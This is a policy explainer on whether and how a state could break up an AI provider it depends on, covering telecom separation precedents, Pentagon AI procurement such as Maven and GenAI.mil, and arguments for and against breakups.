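# Breaking up an AI firm that the state depends on: when structural separation is feasible

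## What structural separation is, and how a state comes to depend on an AI firm

Structural separation is when a court, regulator or legislature forces a company to sell part of its business, hand that part to shareholders as a new firm, or stay out of a market next to the one it dominates. Governments have mostly used it on companies that controlled something their rivals needed, such as a telephone network. The best-known case is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which its parent AT&T broke up on 1 January 1984 under a settlement with the Justice Department.

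A government could in principle do the same to a frontier AI provider, meaning a firm that trains and sells access to the most capable general-purpose models. But governments are now large customers of these firms. American soldiers and officials work with models from Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, so a breakup would affect their systems as well as the market. Some people think the state should break up such a firm anyway, others would leave it whole, and a third group would leave its ownership alone but make the state less dependent on it.

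### Forms of separation, from mild to severe

Telecoms regulators developed most of the vocabulary for separation over decades of dealing with companies that owned the only network and also sold services over it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published a list of eight models in 2016 while it was deciding what to do about BT, the former state telephone monopoly. TIM's *International Benchmark*, a survey from the Italian telephone company, presents that list alongside an earlier one by the economist Martin Cave. The main steps are as follows.

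- Accounting separation obliges a firm to keep separate books for two businesses, so that outsiders can see what one charges the other. In EU telecoms law it is a standard remedy.
- Functional separation adds separate management, staff, premises and information systems, while one owner keeps both businesses. BT did this in 2006, when it put its local network into a division called Openreach.
- Legal separation turns the division into a company of its own inside the same group. BT agreed to that for Openreach in 2017.
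- A line-of-business restriction bans the firm from a named market. AT&T accepted one in 1956 in a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court approves and enforces. It could offer only common-carrier communications services, and so, as the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts, it had to stay out of the computer business.
- Divestiture moves part of the firm to different owners by sale or spin-off. AT&T parted with its local telephone companies this way in 1984.

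Ofcom's list also has intermediate steps, such as giving the separated division's managers their own incentives or giving the division a board with independent members. Only the line-of-business restriction and divestiture are strictly structural. Ofcom's version of structural separation combined them, ruling out significant common ownership and banning the separated companies from re-entering each other's markets.

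A behavioural remedy leaves ownership alone and orders the firm to act differently. The 1956 decree also included a remedy of this kind, requiring Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, to license its patents to outsiders for reasonable royalties. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001), behavioural rules limit a firm's ability to shut rivals out, while structural rules remove its incentive to do so. Accounting and functional separation may leave that incentive in place, because one owner still receives the profits.

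Suppose a court told Google to sell cloud capacity to rival model makers on the same terms its Gemini team gets. Google would still gain whenever a rival's model ran badly, so someone would have to keep checking that it complied. If Google sold its cloud business instead, the buyer would have no reason to favour Gemini.

The OECD advises governments to weigh the benefits of structural separation against transition costs and the efficiencies lost by splitting an integrated firm, rather than to prefer separation in every case. It also warns that the boundary between competitive and uncompetitive activities shifts, and that restructuring a firm to follow it would be expensive. This advice concerns regulated industries, and AI is not regulated the way telephony was, but the warning about shifting boundaries applies more strongly to AI, where the leading model changes every few months.

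### Dropping, blacklisting and nationalising a supplier

People often confuse separation with other things a government can do to a supplier. In the simplest case, the government ends the contract or puts the work out to tender again, and the firm loses a customer.

Blacklisting shuts a firm out of a class of government work. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it had been designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused a contract allowing use for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the statute behind the notice, 10 USC 3252, had until then been used against vendors with links to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Rosen adds that the department could instead have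 ended the contract or re-tendered it. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, along with a parallel one under a second law.

Nationalisation changes a firm's owner without splitting the firm up. In 2021, for example, the British Ministry of Defence bought Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker that produces parts for the Royal Navy's submarines.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but was not broken up. If a court had split it up, the Pentagon might have kept buying from one of the resulting companies. The removal of Claude from military systems is therefore good evidence of how fast a state can change models, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a supplier is broken up.

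### The AI stack

An AI service is built on several layers, which the industry calls the stack. Four layers are enough to show where a breakup might split a firm, though Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, also counts data, developer software and distribution among the sources of a firm's power.

| Layer | What it supplies | Some firms active there in late 2026 |
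|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | NVIDIA; Google and Amazon also design their own |
| Cloud computing | Data centres that customers rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle |
| Models | The trained systems | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft |
| Applications | Software that puts a model to work | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Palantir |

Google appears in every row and Microsoft and Amazon in most of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly in models and the applications built on them. SpaceX, a newer case, now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok models (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). In July it was negotiating to sell the Pentagon data-centre capacity (Edwards, *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity*, 2026).

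Integration of this kind can make a service cheaper and more coherent, but it also makes leaving harder. Marciniak points out that a buyer can have several models to choose from and still rely on one cloud or one chip supplier. For example, on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection (a startup that NVIDIA backs), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists avoiding "vendor lock" as an aim. But the other seven companies all buy or rent NVIDIA's chips, and four of the eight sell the cloud capacity that model makers run on, so trouble at one could spread to several.

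### How AI gets into government work

Dependence begins with procurement, which started small. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The journalist Sam Biddle sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting, and that these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, although a prototype contract is supposed to let a buyer try something out.

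The same papers show company engineers working closely with the department, and OpenAI's later agreement reportedly places engineers with security clearances inside the Pentagon. The suppliers' employees therefore hold some of the knowledge of how these systems work, and a breakup would have to assign them to one successor firm or another.

Even after a government signs a contract for a model, security officials must approve the system for each network it will run on. This approval is called accreditation, and officials must review the system again when it changes. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by impact level. Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 refers to more sensitive networks, though Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term semi-official.

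Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI. By June the expected date was early July, as Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. The product arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. The launch came almost seven months after the announcement, although OpenAI already held a Pentagon contract. Testing may not explain the whole delay, but if a breakup moved a model to a new company with new data centres and new staff, officials would have to decide how much of the old approval carried over.

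A ministry can also depend on an AI firm from which it buys nothing directly, because another company's product uses the firm's model. The Maven Smart System combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps so that commanders can choose targets and follow operations. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the government owns the software, which the data company Palantir developed. Maven relied on Claude until the department moved it to other models in 2026. Rosen writes that Britain's Ministry of Defence also gets Claude mainly through Palantir.

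Maven has grown quickly. A five-year contract in 2024 was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The contract ceiling now exceeds $1 billion, and in March the deputy defense secretary ordered the services to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget.

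Another official credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that figure doesn't show how many strikes the military would have managed without the software. Routine use is better evidence of dependence. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, and on 1 October it extended access from selected units to the whole service. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

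Staff habits add to the dependence. One official estimated that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the second Trump administration. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and by late September 2026 some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. In the same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, relayed that higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures conflict if they count the same thing, since a weekly total cannot exceed an all-time one.

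Either way, a person who opened the portal once may count as a user. Officials' accounts vary. One said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the tool to an inbox. Losing GenAI.mil would matter little to the second official.

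### Three degrees of dependence

For the purposes of a breakup, a state depends on a supplier when public bodies could not replace it quickly without losing an important function. What would stop working without the supplier, and for how long, is a better guide to this dependence than the number of users.

Dependence is mildest when staff like a tool but could replace it. Most use of GenAI.mil is probably of this kind. The portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok side by side, so if one disappeared, staff would complain, rebuild some prompts and agents, and carry on with another.

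A component that other systems call is harder to lose. The model inside Maven is an example. Users see Maven, and may not know or care whose model answers. Engineers can replace the model, but it takes months because they have to reconnect the software, test how the new model behaves in each task, and get security approval again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, roughly six months after the department decided to drop it. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

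Dependence is most serious when nothing else could do the job in time. Maven as a whole may be approaching this point. Once a service abandons its manual procedure, the people who knew it move on, and the official fallback may no longer work. Secure computing capacity may also have no substitute. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and it is asking Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would run.

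Neither candidate is a model. That is only a hint, because outsiders know little about what intelligence agencies use, but it suggests that the dependence hardest to undo may lie in applications and data centres, while most of the public quarrel has been about model makers. It also means that a firm such as Google, which sells the Pentagon both models and cloud services, could be easy to replace in one office and nearly impossible to replace in another. Whether a government could break up such a firm then turns on five questions:

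1. Which law would permit the split, and how long would the case take?
2. Would defence or intelligence officials object, and could their objection stop it?
3. What would the transition cost, and in what order would the parts have to move?
4. Can anyone divide the firm into parts that each work on their own?
5. Could public bodies keep operating while their supplier changed shape?

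## The case for breaking up a firm the state relies on

People who want to break up the largest technology firms usually begin with prices and competition. They also argue that a supplier the state cannot drop can dictate terms to it, and that when such a supplier fails, part of the government fails too. They conclude that the state's dependence is a reason to split the firm before that dependence grows. Most of the writing behind this view dates from 2020 to 2024 and is about Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook, so it applies better to an integrated firm such as Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

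### Few suppliers at the bottom of the stack

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), covers the AI stack layer by layer, using market figures from 2021 to 2023. In chips, NVIDIA had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics processors that AI runs on. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. Samsung was the only other company that could make chips as small, and only the Dutch firm ASML built the machines that print such chips.

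In cloud computing, Amazon had more than 30 per cent of the market and Microsoft about 20, with Google third. Narechania and Sitaraman expect this to last because data centres are very expensive to build and customers find it hard to leave. A customer who changes provider may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and pay a fee to take its data out. Some businesses said that even a 20 per cent discount would not make them move.

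Models are expensive to train, and a model with many users collects fresh data from them, which improves it and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman infer from this that only one or a few foundation models are likely to survive for each kind of task. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, since at least seven large American firms build models. Their point about the infrastructure that models run on has held up better. A company without data centres has to rent them to build a model or to run an open-source one at scale, often from a firm that sells a competing model.

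Narechania and Sitaraman expect harms that include high prices, favouritism, and weaker security and resilience. A company that sells both access to its model and its own applications could charge rival application makers more, or keep the best version of the model for itself. A cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake at a cloud provider could stop dozens of AI applications at once, and because the clouds do not interoperate, customers could not easily restart on another. If a military used one foundation model for everything from designing hardware to automated responses, a flaw in that model would affect all of those uses. Narechania and Sitaraman present these as risks and do not cite a case in which a military has suffered one.

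### Why they prefer rules to lawsuits

In the United States, the obvious remedy for a monopoly is an antitrust suit. Narechania and Sitaraman want those suits to continue but doubt that they are enough. Courts act after the harm, on one company at a time, and a case can take years. By then, it may be impossible to undo the concentration.

They also think the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win. In a 2009 case, internet providers that bought wholesale access to AT&T's lines complained that the company charged them high prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale, so it did not have to treat them as well as its own business. A cloud company accused of overcharging rival model makers would probably rely on that ruling.

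Rules set in advance avoid some of this. Narechania and Sitaraman take as their model the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, stopped railroads from carrying goods made by companies in which they had a stake. Officials can enforce a rule like that fairly easily because they only need to check whether a railroad owns the mining company, while a behavioural rule needs constant checking.

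For AI, they most favour separating cloud computing from everything above it, so that cloud companies would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, with no models or applications of their own to favour. They would still want rules on equal treatment, since an independent cloud company could overcharge or turn away customers it disliked. They leave open whether chips and cloud should also be separated, because designing the two together may bring benefits and outsiders find it hard to tell a company's engineering reasons from its commercial ones.

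Advocates of separation argue that AI does not move too fast to regulate, because the industry's layers change more slowly than its models. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology*: early on, regulators know too little about a technology to control it well, and later the industry is too entrenched for them to control it at all. Government customers worsen the later problem, because every office that rebuilds its work around a system such as Maven makes it harder to change suppliers.

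### The cuts on offer

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology firms, gives a longer list of possible separations in its short policy page *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. Four of the separations concern AI directly.

- Cloud companies could not take part in the market for foundation models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each have to choose between the two.
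- Big Tech firms would have to divest their cloud businesses from the rest of the company.
- Foundation-model companies could not enter other markets related to AI. Read strictly, this might stop OpenAI from selling applications built on its own models.
- Chip designers could not invest in AI developers, which would rule out NVIDIA's backing of Reflection.

The page also suggests keeping Big Tech from owning energy companies and data centres, and it combines all this with rules set in advance against companies favouring their own products. It lists the proposals without arguing for each one, and it does not discuss government customers. The first two would matter most to a defence ministry, because they would change who runs the data centres that hold its systems.

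### A supplier the state cannot drop

The security argument for a breakup is older than the AI boom. Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, called the claim that a breakup would endanger the country "backwards". Part of his case was that the companies' business in China gave Beijing leverage over them and helped its military. That part is now dated, as Laskai and Foster (2024), in an essay on antitrust and national security, report that American technology companies had since soured on China, although Apple remained deeply involved there.

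Sitaraman also argues from the consolidation of the American defence industry. He cites a 2019 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that 67 per cent of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition. One contractor, TransDigm, bought up makers of rare but essential aircraft parts and raised the prices. Another, L3, went on winning contracts after admitting that it had knowingly supplied defective weapon sights. Sitaraman expects the Pentagon to become just as locked in to technology companies. The analogy is strongest where the Pentagon has no alternative, as with those aircraft parts.

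Laskai and Foster give an example from computing. Four companies submitted final bids for the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar JEDI cloud contract, but the department judged two of them, IBM and Oracle, inadequate, which left it with two choices. The choice has since widened without a breakup, and Oracle is now among the companies with agreements to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Supporters of a breakup also argue that a monopolist has little reason to keep spare capacity. Alcoa, which had a near-monopoly of American aluminium, held back production before the Second World War. When mobilisation began, the country ran short and the government had to pay for new plants. Computing capacity is a fairly close parallel, since a war would suddenly raise demand for it and data centres take a long time to build.

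A third worry is technology monoculture. When everyone uses the same system, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it everywhere. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows had about 94 per cent of the market for consumer operating systems, so a virus written for Windows could disable computers across the country.

Some on the right also make this case. Ellis and Frederick (2022), in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describe big tech companies' security arguments as self-serving and expect new competitors to make the country safer.

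The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest recent test of the claim that a supplier can dictate terms, and it gives the case for a breakup mixed support. Anthropic did refuse the military's terms, and Emil Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, as Laskai and Foster would have argued. But Anthropic is mainly a model maker, so separating clouds from models would hardly have affected it. The department benefited instead from a separation that already existed. Maven's software and its model came from different companies, so engineers could replace the model and keep the rest.

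### Whether sheltered industries grow weak

Advocates of a breakup also have to answer the objection that it would slow American technology down. In *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, a 2026 draft, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that an industry that escapes antitrust enforcement weakens over time and becomes easier for foreign rivals to disrupt. He thinks enforcement helps because firms with rivals have to keep improving, and because new industries can grow up next to a dominant firm once it loses control of a bottleneck.

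Wu compares four American industries that all depended on new technology, had economies of scale and received research help from the government. In computing and telecommunications, the Justice Department sued AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and Intel. It was more lenient with the car and aircraft industries. It prepared a case against General Motors in the 1960s but never filed it, and in the 1990s the government let Boeing buy its rival McDonnell Douglas. Computing and telecommunications went on to produce new leaders and new industries, including software and the internet, while Boeing, General Motors and Ford still dominate theirs.

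Wu admits that four industries are a small sample and that they differed in many other ways. Foreign competition is one, though he notes that American computing also faced Japanese and European rivals. A bigger problem for the case for separation is that the government broke up only one of the four companies sued, AT&T. Microsoft settled. IBM, under pressure from its case, began selling software separately from hardware, and Laskai and Foster credit that change with making room for Microsoft and Apple. So Wu's comparison is decent evidence that antitrust pressure does not ruin an industry and may strengthen it, but much weaker evidence on whether a forced sale works better than the threat of one.

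The research on company size that Laskai and Foster review supports the same conclusion. Firms with larger research programmes tend to get fewer patents per dollar, and their inventions tend to be more incremental. Laskai and Foster note that ChatGPT came from OpenAI, then a small company, rather than from one of the giants. They also concede that AT&T's monopoly profits paid for Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. Sitaraman replies that AT&T also suppressed inventions that threatened it. In the 1930s its engineers developed a recording device that could have become an answering machine, but managers blocked it because they feared people would use the telephone less.

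### What has to be true

The state's dependence on a firm counts in favour of breaking it up only if the resulting firms stay capable, since a ministry gains nothing from two suppliers that have both fallen behind. *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that defends large firms, argues that the five largest American technology companies spend more than $150 billion a year on research and that a breakup would fragment this spending.

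Sitaraman's answer to this in 2020 was that the separated companies would still be enormous and that the government could spend much more on research itself. But he wrote before the cost of building a leading model had risen very far, and the evidence he later gathered with Narechania weakens his answer. They attribute the market's concentration to the fact that only a few very rich companies can afford to train foundation models. If they are right, a model business cut off from its parent's cloud revenue has to find that money somewhere else. Laskai and Foster mention that Google's parent company absorbed losses of more than half a billion dollars at its AI laboratory DeepMind in 2018 alone, and that OpenAI, founded as a non-profit, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 largely because of the cost of computing. It is unclear whether AI Now's proposed ban on cloud companies taking part in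 the model market would also forbid an investment like Microsoft's. If it would, a separated model business could not turn to cloud companies for the money it needs.

Scale can be funded without common ownership. In the 1980s fourteen American chip makers and the federal government pooled research in the SEMATECH consortium, and Laskai and Foster suggest something similar for AI and cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman propose public data centres alongside private ones. The Pentagon's request for government-owned centres to train models on classified data is a step in that direction, though it comes from a security rule and is unrelated to breaking up firms.

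The state must also be able to buy the same thing from more than one firm, and whether a breakup helps with that depends on how the firm is divided. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the Pentagon would benefit from being able to drop Google's model without disturbing its data centres, but it would have no more clouds or models to choose from than before. To create another supplier of cloud computing, a court or regulator would have to divide the data centres themselves between two owners. Neither AI Now's list nor Narechania and Sitaraman's separation of cloud from the layers above it would do that.

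Proponents of a breakup hope that new suppliers will follow, because a cloud company with no model of its own will welcome every model maker as a customer. That is plausible, and Wu cites as precedent the new industries that grew around the old telephone network after AT&T's breakup. But new suppliers could take many years to emerge, and a ministry needs an alternative that security officials have already approved for its networks. GenAI.mil has three models that meet this requirement. Maven may have no substitute, and splitting up the companies that supply its models would not create one.

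## The case for leaving such a firm whole

Opponents of a breakup agree that the state depends on a few technology firms, and conclude that it should be careful not to weaken them. They do not generally ask for an exemption from the law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2025 that enforcers should remedy particular violations and stop treating size itself as an offence. Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, wants Congress to require the antitrust agencies to weigh international competitiveness and consult the Pentagon, among others, before bringing any major case against a company exposed to world trade.

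Foster and Arnold (2020) gave the fullest list of ways a breakup might harm a military, though they did not oppose one. In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they asked whether smaller companies would invent less (innovation), whether the Pentagon would find it harder to buy from them (acquisition), and whether their inventions would leak to adversaries more easily (containment). They left all three questions open. Foster later wrote, with Laskai, the essay that favours antitrust.

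### Money, computers and people in one place

Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and energy, and R Street argues that the companies with the most capital are best placed to supply them. It notes that the top technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI for 2025. Aka (2025) adds in *Tip of the Iceberg*, an ITIF report, that the five largest firms will accept billions of dollars in losses on risky projects that take years to pay off.

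Much of this money comes from advertising. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge*, also from 2025, argues that antitrust cases target the businesses that pay for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing to make Meta sell Instagram, which brought in $32.4 billion in 2021, 27 per cent of Meta's revenue. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, which earns nothing directly but sends people to services that carry advertisements.

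A larger firm may also benefit from having more data. Foster and Arnold cite Google experiments in which an image-recognition model improved with the logarithm of the amount of training data. With that relationship, each doubling of the data yields roughly the same gain, so a company that lost half its data would lose only the gain from one doubling, which is modest. Large companies also often cannot use all the data they hold. A third of executives at large American companies reported that data stuck in separate departments hindered them.

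Losing researchers could hurt more. American AI relies heavily on researchers born abroad, and a successor firm without a big company's immigration lawyers might recruit fewer of them. In fiscal 2019, one per cent of the companies applying for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, received half of all approvals.

The research on firm size is less one-sided than supporters of a breakup suggest. Some studies find that small firms get more patents per dollar, but Foster and Arnold cite others in which large firms produce better inventions, and they think AI may suit large teams of specialists. Like Sitaraman, they expect that the pieces would still be very large. They calculate that a spin-off with a quarter of Alphabet's research budget at the time would have been bigger than 77 of the 100 companies that devote the largest share of their spending to research. The rising cost of models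 has made both their calculation and Sitaraman's expectation less reassuring.

How much scale a breakup would destroy depends on where the court divides the firm. Selling Instagram would cost Meta income but leave its data centres and model builders together. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would deprive Gemini of both money and computers. Dividing the laboratory between two owners would probably do the most harm, though neither AI Now nor Narechania and Sitaraman propose that.

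Defenders of the scale argument also have to explain OpenAI and Anthropic, which build leading models without a parent company that sells advertising or cloud computing. OpenAI did so partly with Microsoft's money and computers, which suggests that a model maker needs access to a giant's resources more than it needs to belong to one. The claim that common ownership is necessary would be wrong if a separated model business kept up through several generations of models, and would look right if the business fell behind even though it was free to raise money and rent computers from anyone.

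R Street also points out that large firms buy start-ups, which gives the start-ups' investors a way to cash out. But Foster, writing for CSET in 2020, worried that founders were building companies to sell them rather than to compete. Leading technology companies had bought 90 per cent of the successful AI start-ups in Silicon Valley between 2013 and 2018. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, another CSET paper, Corrigan (2025) argues that America needs a competitive market to keep its lead in AI.

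### Foreign rivals and the Xerox case

Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in April 2018 included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The argument is much older than Facebook, as Laskai and Foster recount. Theodore Roosevelt worried in 1912 that American industry would lose the world's markets if it were subdivided, and IBM later warned that its own breakup would be a windfall for European and Japanese producers.

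Pearl (2026), who runs the strategic technologies programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the newest version of this case in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*. According to a Chinese-language digest of the essay, 虎嗅网's *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), Pearl starts from the high fixed costs, long product cycles and worldwide technical standards of industries such as chips and AI, which make a global customer base a self-reinforcing advantage. A breakup could send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, and the American firm might never win them back. It cannot rely on its home market alone, because China's is much larger in many product categories.

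Atkinson's main historical warning is Xerox, which once had about 95 per cent of the American market for plain-paper copiers. The FTC accused it of monopolisation in 1972, and in 1975 Xerox settled by agreeing to license its patents cheaply to anyone who asked. In ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), Atkinson says that Xerox also had to give Japanese competitors its written know-how, and that within four years its American market share had fallen below 14 per cent. Japanese firms such as Canon, Sharp and Minolta took most of the lost share. Atkinson adds that the winner today would be China, which, unlike Japan, is not an American ally.

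Patent records support part of this story. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared technology classes in which Xerox had to license a large share of the patents with related classes in which it had to license few or none, before and after 1975. Other companies filed about 160 more US patent applications a year because of the settlement. Almost all the increase came from Japan, and the effect on American firms was too small to distinguish from zero. Xerox filed only 16 to 30 fewer a year than it otherwise would have.

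But the settlement was only one reason the Japanese firms did well. They already had long experience with copier technology, and they built small, cheap machines for offices that made few copies, a part of the market Xerox had ignored. American entrants such as IBM and Kodak went after the high-volume customers Xerox already served. Mamrak therefore attributes the Japanese success to a different business model rather than to nationality, and notes that American buyers gained from it. Prices fell by more than 30 per cent between 1972 and 1977. IBM had also entered the market before the settlement, launching its first plain-paper copier in 1970.

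A bigger problem for the analogy is that nobody broke Xerox up. It kept all its businesses and had to share its technology, which is a behavioural remedy. The closest equivalent in AI would be an order to license a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to any company that wanted them. The Xerox case is a serious warning against such an order, but it is much weaker evidence against a forced sale, which would not put the technology in a foreign rival's hands unless the government let one buy the business.

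ITIF (2022) blames the patent licensing in AT&T's 1956 settlement for passing the transistor to Japanese and European companies, some of which went on to destroy American firms. That settlement, too, left the company whole. Japan's rise also had other causes. Laskai and Foster describe an economy in which the trade ministry, MITI, encouraged companies to coordinate, and American officials in the 1980s believed Japanese research consortia were out-inventing American firms.

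The 1984 breakup of AT&T would be a fairer test, and some policy experts blame it for America's lack of a rival to Huawei in 5G. Laskai and Foster call that reading credulous. Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE had enormous state subsidies and a protected home market. On the other side, ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) rejects the claim by Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, that past cases against American technology leaders were a success.

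Evidence that foreign customers stayed with the successor firms, or moved to other American suppliers, would refute the rivalry argument. Nobody can have that evidence before a breakup, so almost any company can claim that a case against it would help China. Pearl would make the company name the capability at risk and explain, step by step, how the case would damage that capability, and then have security officials check the explanation independently. Pearl does not want security to become an exemption from antitrust. An essay in the Network Law Review is somewhat sympathetic to the concern about rivals but still warns that governments can use "national champions" as a pretext for protecting inefficient companies.

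### Keeping models out of adversaries' hands

A thief who gains access to a model's weights can copy the whole model, so a country's lead may depend on the least careful company that holds the weights. Foster and Arnold observe that small firms often cannot afford to resist hackers working for a state. Facebook, by contrast, expected to spend more on safety and security in 2019 than its entire revenue when it went public in 2012. If a court split a laboratory and gave each half a copy of its best model, two companies would have to guard that model, each with a smaller budget.

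Separating a cloud business from a model business would add less risk. The model would run on another company's machines, as OpenAI's models have on Microsoft's. Foster and Arnold also doubt that successors the size of YouTube would have weak security, and they note that a very large company has more systems for intruders to attack. China's efforts to acquire AI technology had in any case relied mainly on legal means, such as buying it or recruiting people who understood it.

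A record of model thefts, broken down by company size, could settle much of this. If mid-sized laboratories had their models stolen no more often than the largest companies did, the containment argument would be much weaker. Such a record would be hard to compile, because companies may not notice a theft and governments may keep it secret.

### When the state is a customer

Concerns about scale, foreign rivals and theft would apply even if no government bought anything from the firm. A government that depends on the firm also has to worry about whether the systems it uses will keep working during a breakup, and whether they will be less reliable afterwards.

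A company that runs the data centres, the model and the application can trace a fault through all of them. Foster and Arnold warn that when separate companies supply the parts, the product can suffer because nobody controls the whole. They cite research in which short or vague contracts often failed in projects involving advanced innovation. They also expect firms that rely on contracts for computing power to be more exposed if a supplier fails. The Pentagon made a similar case for AT&T's unified network before the 1984 breakup.

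Laskai and Foster give a recent example of how a dominant company can help contain a cyberattack. After Russian hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds, a network-management tool that thousands of government and corporate systems used, Microsoft released a Windows update that quarantined the code and greatly slowed its spread. Microsoft could do this because about half of the world's personal computers ran Windows 10. A separate Windows company with the same customers could have done it too, so the example is a stronger argument for keeping Windows whole than for keeping it together with Microsoft's cloud business.

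Military AI already works across company boundaries, as the replacement of Claude inside Maven showed. That counts against the idea that only an integrated supplier is dependable. But Palantir and the model makers were separate companies that chose to connect their products, whereas a breakup would split systems that may not have been designed to be separated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, which takes no position on how concentrated the market should be, raises the possibility that breaking up an AI laboratory, or even ordering it to share data, might disrupt systems or oversight that national security relies on.

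The Pentagon might also find it harder to buy from the successors, because its slow contracting and expensive certification favour companies that can pay for specialist staff. Foster and Arnold do not think this would trouble the largest pieces, since Amazon's cloud business alone had about as much revenue in 2018 as Raytheon, one of the biggest defence contractors. They also see a possible gain, because a smaller company that depended on government work would have a strong reason to design products for soldiers. Microsoft and Google had little reason to do so, since in 2016 Microsoft earned less than one per cent of its revenue from defence contracts and Google earned none.

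Intelligence agencies also depend on these firms for data. American law can compel American companies to hand over data on foreign suspects, so the agencies learn more when foreigners use American platforms. Laskai and Foster think the agencies could lose some of this intelligence if a breakup pushed users towards Chinese services. But an American successor would still have to obey the same law, and the concern applies mainly to social networks, email and search rather than to the models inside Maven.

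Researchers could test the claim about reliability by comparing outage and incident records from government systems that one company runs with records from systems that several companies supply. The worry about disruption would prove exaggerated if a successor firm kept a classified system running and renewed the system's accreditation during the split. Disruption is also temporary, so on its own it justifies a slow and careful breakup rather than none. But a supplier that fears a breakup has a reason to make its government customers more dependent in the meantime.

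## The case for reducing dependence without a breakup

A third group would leave the firm's ownership alone and change how the state buys from it, so that officials could drop any one supplier and keep working. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns in *Who Will Make Money on AI* that a too-big-to-fail provider at any layer of the AI stack may erode the government's power to protect national security. But CNAS also warns that a more decentralised market might make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety, and it recommends a flexible policy framework over rigid rules.

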